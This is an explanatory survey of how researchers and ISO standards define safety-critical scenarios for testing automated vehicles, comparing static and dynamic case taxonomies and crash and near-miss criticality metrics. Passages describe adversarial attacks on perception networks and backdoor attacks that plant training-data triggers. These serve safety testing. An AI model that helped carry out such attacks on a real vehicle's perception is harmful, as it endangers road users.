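# What counts as a safety-critical scenario in autonomous driving: static cases, dynamic cases and the missing common definition

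## Driving scenarios and why a definition of "safety-critical" is needed

Engineers who test automated vehicles use the term "safety-critical scenario" for the traffic situations they concentrate on, since most driving is uneventful and teaches them little about whether a vehicle is safe. Some use it to mean crashes and near misses. Others mean conditions that make harm more likely, such as fog, or rare and unfamiliar scenes, or whatever makes one particular system fail. Li and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that no clear definition existed, but the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already published one. Its standard 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022), defines a critical scenario as one that includes at least one risk factor. It is unclear whether researchers, test engineers and regulators share that definition or any other.

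### How an automated car drives

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire task of driving on a sustained basis, though perhaps only on certain roads or in certain weather. This definition is close to the wording of ISO 34501 (*Road vehicles*, 2022), a vocabulary of test terms. The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and only systems at Level 3 or above count as an ADS. Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) note in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* that at Levels 1 and 2 the driver must watch the system at all times and step in at once when it goes wrong. From Level 3 upward, responsibility passes to the vehicle.

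Engineers commonly divide the work of an ADS into three stages. First, perception software uses readings from cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and other instruments to work out what is on the road, where it is and how fast it is moving. Planning software then predicts what other road users will do next and chooses a path and a speed. Control software converts that choice into steering, braking and power.

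Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so a planner cannot brake for a pedestrian whom the perception software has missed. Weather can disturb all three stages. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), standard 34503, mentions poor visibility, degraded sensor readings and changes in the road surface. On ice, an ADS may detect the pedestrian, brake at the right moment and still slide. But an error in an early stage does not always affect how the car drives. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which sudden glare makes a camera miss the car in front for a single frame. The tracking software, which follows objects from one frame to the next, will very likely fill the gap.

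Suppose an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps into its path 30 metres ahead. The sun is low and shines into the car's camera. These facts do not establish whether the perception software detects the pedestrian, whether the car stops, or whether anyone gets hurt. Researchers who accept these facts can still disagree about whether the encounter is safety-critical.

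### Scenes, scenarios and the operational design domain

A carmaker cannot realistically drive an ADS far enough to establish statistically whether it is safe. Riedmaier and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 11 billion miles on American roads to show, with sufficient confidence, that automated vehicles have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers by a set factor. They also cite a German estimate of about 6.6 billion kilometres for a motorway system. Many engineers therefore divide driving into short episodes and test those, typically in simulation.

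ISO 34501 defines a scene as a "snapshot of all entities" and the relationships between them. The entities include the vehicle under test (the ego vehicle), fixed surroundings and other road users. A scenario is a "sequence of scenes", usually one that includes the ego vehicle and its interactions as it drives. In the pedestrian example, the instant the pedestrian's foot leaves the kerb is a scene, and the scenario runs until the car has stopped, passed or hit someone. In a similar example from ISO, a test vehicle approaches at a preset speed, and the pedestrian's first step into the street is the trigger that starts the scenario. The vehicle is expected to slow to a stop and wait until the pedestrian has crossed.

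Riedmaier and colleagues found no common understanding of how long a scenario lasts and, from experience, put the typical length at around ten seconds. The length matters because a scenario that begins when the pedestrian steps out does not show whether a careful driver would already have slowed down for the low sun.

ISO also classifies the things in a scenario as static or dynamic, depending on whether they change state during the scenario. A tree is normally static, but it is dynamic in a test of how an ADS responds to a falling tree.

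Level 3 and Level 4 systems do not have to cope with every scenario. Each is designed for a particular operational design domain (ODD). *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, follows the engineering society SAE in defining it as the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions on weather, place, time of day and traffic. ISO 34503 gives the example of an ADS that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and up to 40 km/h in rain. An ODD describes conditions, whereas a scenario also describes what road users do in them and when. Testers can use the ODD to decide whether a scenario lies inside it, outside it or on its boundary, but ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that happens where the vehicle drives. Zhang and colleagues say that an ADS should tolerate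 some bad behaviour by other people and that the ODD should specify how much, but they know of no method for defining an ODD completely.

### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail. A cut-in, in which another car moves into the ego vehicle's lane close ahead, can illustrate these levels.

The functional scenario is a description in words: on a dry motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves over in front of the ego vehicle. FAME's *Functional scenario* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy of terms for automated transport, specifies natural language, in general without physical values. To get a logical scenario, engineers turn the words into parameters and give some of them ranges; FAME's *Logical scenario* (2025) adds that a probability distribution can represent the range. A concrete scenario has one explicit value for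 each parameter. With invented figures, the same cut-in might look like this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 80 to 130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| How much slower the other car is | 10 to 40 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 6 s | 3 s |

A simulator needs the values in the last column. If a team tries ten values of each parameter in every combination, it gets 10,000 concrete scenarios from a one-sentence description, and someone has to choose among them. FAME's *Concrete scenario* (2025) also lists a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes for Automated Driving* that engineers specify abstract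 scenarios through constraints. They might require the ego vehicle to be slower than another car for ten seconds and at least as fast for the next ten. Software then has to solve the constraints to find concrete scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a logical scenario, which uses numbers, never fully captures the functional scenario, which uses words, because nobody can list all the relevant parameters. For example, the four parameters of the cut-in do not include the height of the sun, so a team could run all 10,000 variants and learn nothing about glare.

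### Harm, risk, hazard and triggering condition

Definitions of a critical scenario use four terms from safety engineering, which Zhang and colleagues take from earlier ISO standards. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health. Risk is the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's faulty behaviour. A triggering condition is a condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction that could lead to hazardous behaviour.

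In the pedestrian example, the low sun is a triggering condition if it makes the perception software miss the pedestrian. The failure to brake in time is the hazard, and any injury to the pedestrian is the harm. Zhang and colleagues add that a hazard leads to harm only in what they call a "safety-critical operational situation", such as a short gap to the car in front on a motorway. On an empty road, the same failure to brake would hurt nobody. So even within one paper, "safety-critical" can describe the traffic around the car, while "critical scenario" covers the whole episode, including the low sun.

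### What people use a definition for

One reason test engineers need a definition is to choose which scenarios to test. Riedmaier and colleagues exclude cut-ins where the other car enters far ahead and is pulling away, because they consider these irrelevant to a safety assessment. For the remaining cases, ISO 34505 (*Road vehicles*, 2025) provides ranking criteria, including criticality. It suggests measuring criticality by a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected relative speed at impact. Following another car slowly in a traffic jam scores low, while a much slower car cutting in close ahead scores high. ISO adds that the rating may differ between ADSs because their ODDs and driving tasks differ. Rating conditions one at a time can also understate the danger. ISO 34502 gives the example of snow, unfavourable light and an aggressive cut-in, which can be very dangerous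 together even when each is mild.

The same engineers search recorded data for scenarios. ISO 34505 lists crash databases from police and insurers, recordings of ordinary driving, logs from an ADS's own sensors and drone measurements as sources. To search any of these, an engineer needs a rule that software can apply, and that rule follows from the definition of "safety-critical". If the glare hides the pedestrian completely, the car never brakes and the pedestrian jumps back in time, no crash database will contain the episode. A filter for hard braking will also miss it, because the system failed to detect the pedestrian and so the car didn't brake. An engineer would find the episode only by searching by distance between road users, or for pedestrians in low sun.

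Manufacturers also want to claim that their tests cover the dangers. ISO 34502 requires a set of test scenarios that sufficiently covers the relevant scenario space, and ISO 34503 requires a comparison of the test set with the ODD. A claim that tests cover 95% of the dangerous scenarios tells us very little unless we know which scenarios count as dangerous. Riedmaier and colleagues stress that passing every test does not guarantee an ADS's safety in the rest of the ODD. Mathematical proof could provide that guarantee, but in 2020 it did not scale to systems this complex. Assessing overall safety from individual test results also requires knowing how often each kind of scenario occurs. ISO 34505 notes that a concrete scenario with exact values of continuous quantities has a probability of zero, so engineers can assign a frequency only to a set of similar scenarios, and they need a definition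 to decide which scenarios belong in that set.

Readers of research also struggle to tell whether two papers count the same thing. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on how to find critical scenarios. They had to search for "challenging", "risky", "hazardous", "complex" and "safety-relevant" scenarios, as well as "corner case" and "falsification", and they extended the list over three rounds until they found no new synonyms. Some of this variation is only in vocabulary, but they also report that the literature defines the concept itself in several ways. A paper that claims to find more critical scenarios than another may therefore just have a looser definition.

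The definition also matters for vehicle approval, because in ISO's framework the results of scenario testing feed into the approval process. ISO says that one advantage of starting from the scenario is that the analysis depends very little on how a given ADS works inside, so a regulator can reuse it for different systems. Defining safety-critical scenarios by what one particular system gets wrong gives up much of that advantage. Riedmaier and colleagues also warn regulators against using a small set of standard scenarios, because developers would optimise for them and the result might not reflect how the vehicle really drives. A regulator who accepts both points needs a definition general enough to produce new test cases, which a fixed list cannot do.

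### Two teams, one system

Two teams can honestly report very different collision rates for the same system if they define "safety-critical" differently. In a hypothetical example, both teams analyse the same 10,000 simulated scenarios, in which one ADS collided 20 times. The first team calls a scenario safety-critical if it ended in a crash or a near miss. It finds 100 such scenarios and reports that the system collides in 20% of them. The second team counts every scenario with a condition that raises risk, such as glare or a pedestrian close to the kerb. It finds 2,000, which include 16 of the 20 collisions, and reports a rate of 0.8%.

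The two teams could even disagree about whether a software update made the system safer. Suppose the developer improves the software and reruns the 10,000 scenarios. Collisions fall from 20 to 10, and the total of collisions and near misses falls from 100 to 40. The first team's rate rises from 20% to 25%, which suggests a less safe system, because near misses fell by a larger proportion than collisions. The second team still has 2,000 safety-critical scenarios, because the software doesn't affect the sun's position. With 8 collisions among them, its rate halves to 0.4%.

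## The division into static and dynamic cases

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides safety-critical scenarios into static and dynamic cases. In a static case, the car is in danger because something such as a doctored road sign or thick fog can mislead its perception software. In a dynamic case, the danger comes from the behaviour of other road users, such as a driver who swerves into the car's lane.

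Li and colleagues begin their proposal by criticizing test reports in which Tesla and Waymo claimed that automated driving is safer than human driving. They call the reports biased because the systems drove in common, simple conditions like those in their training. They want tests to cover the situations in which accidents happen, and they see two gaps in earlier research on these situations.

One gap is that no standard defines what belongs in such a test. Researchers who studied adversarial attacks (deliberate alterations that make a perception model err) looked only at the appearance of objects such as vehicles and signs. They left out severe weather, blur and other unintended disturbances. Researchers who studied dangerous traffic made surrounding vehicles cause collisions, but only in a few predefined manoeuvres such as right turns and lane changes.

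The other gap, which Li and colleagues call the "AI-to-system semantic gap", is that a perception error, like the single frame lost to glare, may not change how the car drives. A count of detection errors therefore doesn't measure how dangerous the errors are. Li and colleagues built a framework for testing both single components and whole driving systems, though they ran the static cases only on object detectors and the dynamic cases only on driving programs.

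### The branches of the classification

Static cases include adversarial attacks, which can be digital or physical. In a digital attack, the attacker adds a small perturbation δ to an image x before it reaches the neural network, so that the network gives a wrong answer for x + δ despite giving the right one for x. To find δ, the attacker maximises the network's error while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε, which makes the change too slight for a person to notice. Some attackers know everything about the network ("white-box" attacks), and others can only send it images and observe the answers ("black-box" attacks). An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

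An attacker can't edit individual pixels of a real street, so a physical attack alters an object or the light that falls on it. The alteration has to keep working as the camera's position, the lighting and the background change. An attacker who can reach the object may stick a printed patch on it or wrap its whole surface in a misleading texture. From a distance, the attacker can use a projector, a laser or a torch, and some attacks use shadows.

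Li and colleagues also count natural distribution shift as static, and they expect it to be more common on real roads than attacks. The term means that the system meets scenes that it rarely saw in training. They sort these by origin:

- Environment noise comes from the surroundings. They test snow, rain, fog and sunlight.
- Sensor noise comes from imperfections in the instruments. They test three statistical patterns of noise (uniform, Gaussian and impulse) and also show an overexposed photograph as an example.
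- Object noise comes from the shape, state or viewing angle of the thing itself. They test changes of scale, shear, rotation and motion blur, and they show novel and anomalous objects as examples.

Real images with these disturbances are hard to collect and expensive to label, so Li and colleagues wrote software that adds the disturbances to existing driving images at five strengths.

Dynamic cases are sequences in which other road users create the danger. There are three ways to produce them. Data-driven methods extract or imitate risky episodes in recorded traffic, but these are so rare that a model has few examples to learn from. Knowledge-based methods use traffic rules, accident statistics or expert judgement. Li and colleagues take eight situations of this kind, including red-light running and unprotected left turns, from a summary of pre-crash traffic by the US National Highway Traffic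 Safety Administration. They prefer adversarial methods, in which software controls the surrounding vehicles and learns how to make the ego vehicle fail.

A driving program is normally trained to maximise a reward for driving well. The adversarial method instead trains an adversary to minimise the ego vehicle's reward. Without further constraints, the adversary might drive across a pavement to cause a collision, so designers add terms to the objective that keep adversarial vehicles on the drivable surface and at a safe distance from one another.

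A related method searches for a dangerous path that another vehicle could take. It scores each path by multiplying three probabilities: that the vehicle would take this path in the current traffic, that the ego vehicle would respond in a certain way, and that the two paths would then end in a collision. A path that guarantees a crash still gets a low score if hardly any driver would take it.

### The case for the division

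The division fits the way engineers run tests. A test of an object detector needs images or lidar readings, but a test of a planner needs much less. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, say that testers can represent a scenario for the planner by the paths of moving objects, or by software that controls those objects. A team that runs only one of these tests leaves much of the ADS unexamined, because a planner test without images cannot show that fog hides a pedestrian, and a detector test on foggy images cannot show that the planner brakes too late.

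Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) give some independent support in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. They point out that engineers can test a motion planner without simulating roadside structures or environmental conditions, which can interfere with perception.

Li and colleagues can also claim to have joined two largely separate bodies of research. Of the eight earlier test platforms they compare, PASS covered adversarial attacks but did not generate dangerous traffic, while ANTI-CARLA and D2RL did the reverse. None of the eight covered natural distribution shift.

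But the two fields already had some overlap. In the same comparison, Li and colleagues credit the SafeBench platform with both physical attacks and generated traffic. Its creators, Xu, Ding and colleagues, had already named adversarial manipulation and natural distribution shifts together in *SafeBench* (2022) as threats to systems such as automated cars. Li and colleagues also cite a classification by Breitenstein and colleagues that ranges from overexposed pixels through bad weather to encounters that could end in a collision. Their main addition was to put weather, sensor noise and unusual objects into the same test framework as attacks and generated crashes.

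Static and dynamic cases also do not match separate parts of the system exactly. Snow obscures the camera's view, but it can also make the car slide. Li and colleagues' tests add snow to photographs as a pattern, so they do not cover sliding. ISO 34502 has a separate group for disturbances of vehicle control, where a slippery road would fit. A child who runs out from behind a parked van tests both perception and planning, because the perception software has little time to detect her and the planner has little time to react.

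In some newer systems, one neural network turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking commands, without a separate perception module. Li and colleagues leave these "end-to-end" systems to future work. It may be impossible to tell whether a scenario affected such a system's perception or its planning, in which case the classification can't be applied.

### What "static" means

The word "static" has at least three meanings in this literature, and two of them are older than Li and colleagues' paper.

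ISO 34501 uses "static" for things that keep the same state during a scenario, so a single scenario normally contains both static and dynamic things. The standard treats a traffic light as static in a scenario where it stays green and dynamic in one where it changes. Similarly, a tree is usually static but is dynamic in a test where it falls.

Ding and colleagues define a driving scenario as a combination of three sets, S, I and B. S is the static environment, which includes the shape of the road, traffic signs and traffic lights. I holds the initial conditions and properties of the moving objects, and B holds their behaviour over time. In a motorway cut-in, the lanes belong to S, the other car's starting position and speed belong to I, and its lane change belongs to B. Ding and colleagues separate S from I and B because the road and its fixed objects, including traffic lights that change,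 set the background and the long-term goal of the test, while moving objects affect the automated car's short-term decisions.

Li and colleagues call a scenario "static" if it acts on perception. They may have adapted this from Ding and colleagues, whose survey they cite for the three ways of producing dangerous traffic. Later in that survey, Ding and colleagues use "static scenarios" for test cases for software that processes one frame at a time, such as an object detector. Their dynamic scenarios are for planning and control software, which needs a sequence of frames. The two uses are similar, but Ding and colleagues' depends on the input that the software requires. The two also classify weather differently, since Ding and colleagues' discussion of dynamic generation includes methods that search for dangerous weather.

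Other definitions add to the confusion. *Bridging Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Approaches for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2023) uses "static scenario" for a computer file that describes the road network and "dynamic scenario" for the accompanying file that describes what happens there. In *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2020) stay close to ISO's meaning but count only changes that are relevant to the ego vehicle. They usually treat a road as static, but it becomes dynamic if a change in its temperature matters to the car. They accept that relevance is subjective and that the person who composes the scenario typically has to judge it.

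### Four cases on the boundary

Four awkward cases show how much the three main schemes differ. The last is an altered stop sign stuck to the back of a moving truck.

| Case | ISO 34501 | Ding and colleagues' S, I and B | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling snow | Static if it falls steadily, dynamic if it starts, stops or thickens | Probably S, though the definition doesn't mention weather | Static: environment noise |
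| Motion blur | No obvious place | No obvious place | Static: object noise or sensor noise |
| Changing traffic light | Dynamic | S | No branch |
| Altered sign on a moving truck | Dynamic | I for the sign, B for the truck's movement | Static: physical attack |

Both ISO and Ding et al. mention traffic lights explicitly. The other entries for these two sources are interpretations of general wording, so another engineer might fill them in differently. For example, an engineer who treats each snowflake as an entity would call all falling snow dynamic.

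Several schemes avoid the trouble with snow by giving weather its own class. Scholtes and colleagues describe traffic in six layers. They put precipitation in the fifth layer, and vehicles and pedestrians in the fourth, whether or not they are moving. The final draft of ISO 34504 has separate groups of labels for dynamic entities, scenery and environmental conditions. *A Scenario-Based Development Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an earlier split into environmental, static and dynamic parts, and mentions a discussion about whether weather and light should count as part of a scene.

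Li and colleagues classify motion blur as static because it degrades the image, even though it comes from movement. They list it as a type of object noise but put their example photograph of it under sensor noise. Either choice is defensible, since blur requires both relative movement and a camera too slow to freeze it. The other two schemes describe the road and the things on it, whereas blur exists only in the image.

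ISO and Ding and colleagues classify traffic lights in opposite ways. Li and colleagues have no branch for a light that turns red, because it neither deceives the perception software nor counts as a road user. They would include the scenario if glare hid the light or if another driver ran the red light. Scholtes and colleagues put the light itself in the first layer, with the road, and its current colour in the sixth, with digital information.

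The truck scenario is the hardest to describe in Li and colleagues' terms, because it is a static case even though everything that matters in it is moving. In their own simulated tests, the car that carries the misleading pattern is also moving while the detector tries to recognise it. If the truck also brakes hard, the scenario becomes dynamic as well, and Li and colleagues give no rule for a case that is both static and dynamic.

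### A definition by list

Li and colleagues say in their abstract that they provide a definition of safety-critical scenarios. In their conclusion they call the result a "categorization", which is the better word because they list kinds of scenario without saying what makes a member of each kind critical. An intensional definition, as de Gelder and colleagues explain, states the conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a term to apply.

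The classification sets no minimum severity for rain to count as safety-critical. Li and colleagues add rain to images at any of five strengths, which they choose at random in their tests, so mild rain qualifies alongside blinding snow. A team could therefore follow the definition and still assemble a set of "safety-critical" images that mostly show drizzle.

The branches also carry different hidden conditions. A digital attack has to make the network give a wrong answer, since the formula requires the output for the altered image to differ from the true label. Weather needs no such result, and an image with added fog counts even if the detector finds every car in it. An adversarial vehicle aims at a collision, but the eight pre-crash situations count whether or not one occurs. (One of the three driving programs that Li and colleagues tested got through six of the eight without a crash.)

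Li and colleagues describe safety-critical scenarios as "edge cases", as "accident-prone" and as part of the "long-tail" of rare events. These descriptions might supply a common condition, but they don't always apply to the same scenario. Driving in rain is accident-prone in many places but not rare, and an unusual object beside the road may endanger nobody. Ding and colleagues come closer to a criterion because they include a function that scores the risk of each scenario, for instance by collision rate, but they leave the choice of function to the tester.

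A list is still useful because a tester can choose fog, set its strength and run the test without first defining danger. Li and colleagues' list also comes with methods for making new cases, unlike a fixed set of standard scenarios. But the list provides no basis for discarding trivial cases, and it can miss serious ones. One example is a broken-down lorry just beyond the crest of a hill on a clear day. The image is not distorted and no other road user does anything, so the case seems to be neither static nor dynamic, although a car that comes over the crest too fast will hit the lorry.

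### Use of the division in later papers

Li and colleagues submitted their paper on 31 March 2025. In May, a team with the same first author and corresponding author used the term "safety-critical" differently. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of 70 test items based on ISO 34504 and on consumer crash-safety programmes. Cut-ins and pedestrian crossings, which would have been dynamic cases in the March paper, are ordinary test items in this library. They become safety-critical only when the tester adds a natural disturbance or an adversarial attack. In effect, *Safety2Drive* reserves the term for what the March paper classed as static cases.

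This change lets a tester add snow to a cut-in and examine both together, but the usage is still inconsistent. In its introduction, *Safety2Drive* gives jaywalking pedestrians who cause planning failures as an example of safety-critical scenarios, although no one has tampered with the image in that case.

They add a third kind of attack, the backdoor attack, in which someone plants altered examples in the training data so that the model makes errors whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. A model trained on clean data would handle the same trigger correctly. Whether the scenario is dangerous therefore depends on how the particular system was trained, which a description of the road cannot show.

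Other recent papers use the term only for dynamic cases. *RCG* (2025), which presents a method for generating test traffic from recordings of real crashes, describes safety-critical scenarios as accidents and near misses. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes the aim of safety-critical generation as "constructing rare but hazardous interactions", and divides the methods into the same three groups that Li and colleagues use for dynamic cases. Neither paper's account of the term includes fog or doctored signs.

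*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a slightly wider view because it compares earlier reviews of the field. The most common categories in those reviews were functional, logical and concrete scenarios, which are distinguished by level of detail rather than by the source of danger. None of these later papers adopts the division as Li and colleagues first drew it, and their own group had narrowed it within two months. However, a handful of papers cannot establish how a whole field uses a term, and a proposal from 2025 has had little time to spread.

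## The view that a critical scenario is a crash or near miss

On this view, a scenario is critical if it ends in a crash or comes close to one. This definition can include dangerous scenarios missing from Li and colleagues' list, such as the broken-down lorry just beyond the crest of a hill. That scenario is critical if the car hits the lorry, or brakes as hard as it can and stops a metre short. Traffic researchers have studied danger in this way since about 1970, and *RCG* uses "safety-critical" in the same sense.

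Crashes are the harm that everyone in the field wants to prevent, so a definition based on them needs no theory about which conditions are dangerous. It also covers dangers that nobody has thought to list. The same definition works for a human driver and any ADS, and software can apply it to a recording that contains only road users' positions and speeds.

Crashes are too rare to be much use on their own. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) points out that a safety argument that counts only accidents rests on a small sample, so its results can vary widely by chance. Near misses happen far more often, and if they have the same causes as crashes, an engineer can learn from them about crashes that have not happened yet. Most of the case for this view depends on whether near misses and crashes do share causes, which researchers have tested on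 human drivers.

### From traffic conflicts to near-crashes

Westhofen and colleagues trace the idea to General Motors, which in 1968 popularised the study of traffic conflicts as well as accidents. Researchers then needed a way to recognise conflicts without depending on each observer's judgement. In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (1972), Hayward proposed using the time left until the two vehicles would collide. In Sweden, Hydén developed a technique that measures this time at the moment a road user first brakes or swerves, and he called the result the time to accident. On this scale, braking three seconds before the predicted impact is an ordinary correction, while braking half a second before impact is a narrow escape. Allen and colleagues added a measure for crossing paths in 1978.

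Naturalistic driving studies follow particular drivers, whereas conflict researchers mostly watched particular places on the road. The drivers' cars carry cameras and sensors, and no experimenter rides along. In the 100-Car study, an early example, 241 drivers covered about two million miles. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) lists 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 "incidents", in which someone had to take milder evasive action. Only 15 of the crashes appeared in police reports.

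The 100-Car researchers counted any contact that measurably transferred energy as a crash, even a tyre striking a kerb. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) gives the study's definition of a near-crash as any circumstance that "requires a rapid, evasive maneuver" to avoid a crash. The manoeuvre may be steering, braking, accelerating or a combination, and must approach the limits of what the vehicle can do. The participant's car may make the manoeuvre, or another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal may make it.

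The larger American study SHRP 2 had too many recordings for people to watch them all. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, researchers ran a dozen search algorithms on 5,512,900 trip files and checked the results by hand. They confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, and a search for hard braking gave the highest share of valid events. The 100-Car study had found about nine near-crashes for every crash, whereas SHRP 2 found fewer than two. Different search rules and definitions could explain that gap as easily as different driving.

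In 2018, ISO drew on the SHRP 2 vocabulary for a technical report that defines a "safety-critical event". In ISO's *Naturalistic driving studies* (2018), such an event is a conflict, or a series of related conflicts, that involves the vehicle carrying the instruments. A conflict is a situation that leads to one of three results:

- a crash, or a vehicle leaving the road
- a situation in which someone had to take evasive action to avoid one of these
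- an unsafe proximity between the parties

The conflict must be unintended by at least one party. ISO wrote these definitions for people who label video of human driving. Four years later, its standard for testing automated vehicles instead defined a critical scenario by its risk factors. Engineers can therefore cite ISO documents for either view.

The 2018 report also covers close encounters that the 100-Car definition misses. Suppose low sun hides a pedestrian from an automated car, which drives on without slowing and passes just behind her. Nobody had to brake or swerve to avoid a crash, so the encounter is not a near-crash in the 100-Car sense. ISO would count it as a "proximity conflict", in which the parties are not on a collision course but come close to one in time or space. ISO also calls a response urgent when the evasive action required is close to the limit of what the parties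 could manage, whether or not anyone takes it.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

Guo and colleagues set two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. The two must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly associated across settings. They doubted that frequency data could test the first condition directly, so they compared the factors present before each kind of event, such as drowsiness, an icy road or a flat tyre. Crashes had an average of 2.04 contributing factors and near-crashes 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, however, crashes averaged 2.93 factors and near-crashes 2.27, which suggests that drivers who hit the vehicle in front were often in more complicated situations.

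The evidence on frequency is stronger. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with 1.23 times as many crashes. Crashes and near-crashes also rose and fell together almost exactly across weather and lighting conditions. But the ratio between them changed with traffic density, road alignment and surface condition, so a count of near-crashes can't be converted into a count of crashes at a fixed rate.

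Crashes and near-crashes differed most in how often drivers reacted. They reacted in 66% of crashes and 95% of near-crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in 5 of 14 crashes and in all 377 near-crashes. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a near-crash requires somebody to act in time. Guo and colleagues do not count the driver's reaction as a risk factor, so they do not see the difference as an obstacle to using near-crashes to assess risk. The difference matters more for an ADS, because a search for hard braking misses the encounters in which the system never detected the danger.

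Pooling near-crashes with crashes also made every risk factor look less dangerous than in the crash data alone, but made the estimates more precise. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the pooled estimate as a lower bound. They recommend using near-crashes in studies with few crashes, but say that no simple criterion can justify their use for every purpose.

This is fair evidence that near misses are informative about human crashes. It's weaker evidence that they predict crashes, because the drivers' crashes and near-crashes come from the same study period and the analysis covers only 68 crashes. Its relevance to automated driving is also uncertain. Virginia Tech reported that drivers were inattentive just before nearly 80% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes. An ADS fails for other reasons, and the 100-Car data don't show whether an ADS's near misses and crashes have the same causes.

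### Measuring how close an encounter came

Identifying near misses by computer requires a number, called a criticality measure. Westhofen and colleagues reviewed many such measures. Four are enough to show how they differ when applied to the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a pedestrian who steps into its path 30 metres ahead.

**Time-to-collision (TTC)** is the time until two road users would collide if they moved as predicted, usually with constant course and speed. If the prediction contains no collision, TTC is infinite. For a car that follows another in the same lane,

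TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂),

where d is the gap, v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. A pedestrian who stays in the car's path has no speed along it, so TTC is 30 / 13.9, or about 2.2 seconds.

But the pedestrian may keep walking. Suppose she walks at 1.4 m/s and measures half a metre from front to back, and the car is 1.8 metres wide. She clears its path after about 1.6 seconds, roughly half a second before the car arrives. The predicted movements no longer end in a collision, so TTC is infinite even though the car narrowly misses her.

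**Post-encroachment time (PET)** captures that narrow escape. It is the time between the first road user leaving a shared patch of road and the second one entering it:

PET = t_entry (second) − t_exit (first).

If neither changes speed, PET in the example is about 0.5 seconds. Analysts normally calculate PET from a finished recording, so a car can't use it in that form to decide when to brake.

**Required deceleration** is the constant braking that would just avoid a collision. If the vehicle in front keeps a constant speed, the formula is

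a_req = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d).

For the pedestrian who stays in the path, the required deceleration is 13.9² / 60, or about 3.2 m/s². If the ADS takes half a second to respond, the car travels about 7 metres before braking and then needs about 4.2 m/s².

**Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)**, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a set of rules for driving that includes safe distances. Its best-known formula gives the gap that a car needs behind another:

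d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time ρ if it accelerates at the assumed maximum rate, a. The third is the distance it then needs to stop if it brakes at a modest rate, b_min. The last term subtracts the stopping distance of a front car that brakes as hard as possible, at b_max. A negative result counts as zero. An encounter is dangerous in this sense when the actual gap is smaller than d_min, even if neither car brakes and no collision is expected.

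RSS has further rules for pedestrians, but treating this one as a stationary obstacle gives a rough estimate of the distance the car needs. With ρ at half a second and a at 2 m/s², that distance is 35 metres if b_min is 4 m/s² and 26 metres if it is 6 m/s². The car has 30 metres, which is enough only in the second case.

The table applies some example limits to these figures.

| Measure | Value in the example | Rule for "critical" | Critical? |
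|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, pedestrian stays in the path | 2.2 s | Below 3 s | Yes |
| TTC, pedestrian stays in the path | 2.2 s | Below 1.5 s | No |
| TTC, pedestrian keeps walking | Infinite | Below any limit | No |
| PET, neither changes speed | 0.5 s | Below 1 s | Yes |
| Required deceleration, immediate response | 3.2 m/s² | Above 4 m/s² | No |
| RSS distance, b_min of 4 m/s² | 35 m | More than the 30 m available | Yes |
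| RSS distance, b_min of 6 m/s² | 26 m | More than the 30 m available | No |

People who fill in this table can all agree on where the car and the pedestrian were and how fast they moved, but they disagree about what the two will do next, how hard a car should have to brake and where to set the limit. The term "near miss" doesn't specify any of these three.

The measures also leave out different factors. A car approaching a pedestrian at 5 km/h from 3 metres away has the same TTC as the car in the example, but it needs only a tenth of the braking and would do much less damage. Required deceleration depends on speed but not on the road surface. The car in the example needs 3.2 m/s² both on dry asphalt, where almost any car can brake that hard, and on ice, where it may be unable to stop in time. Several measures add an estimate of severity. The Crash Index, for example, combines a version of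 TTC with a term based on speed.

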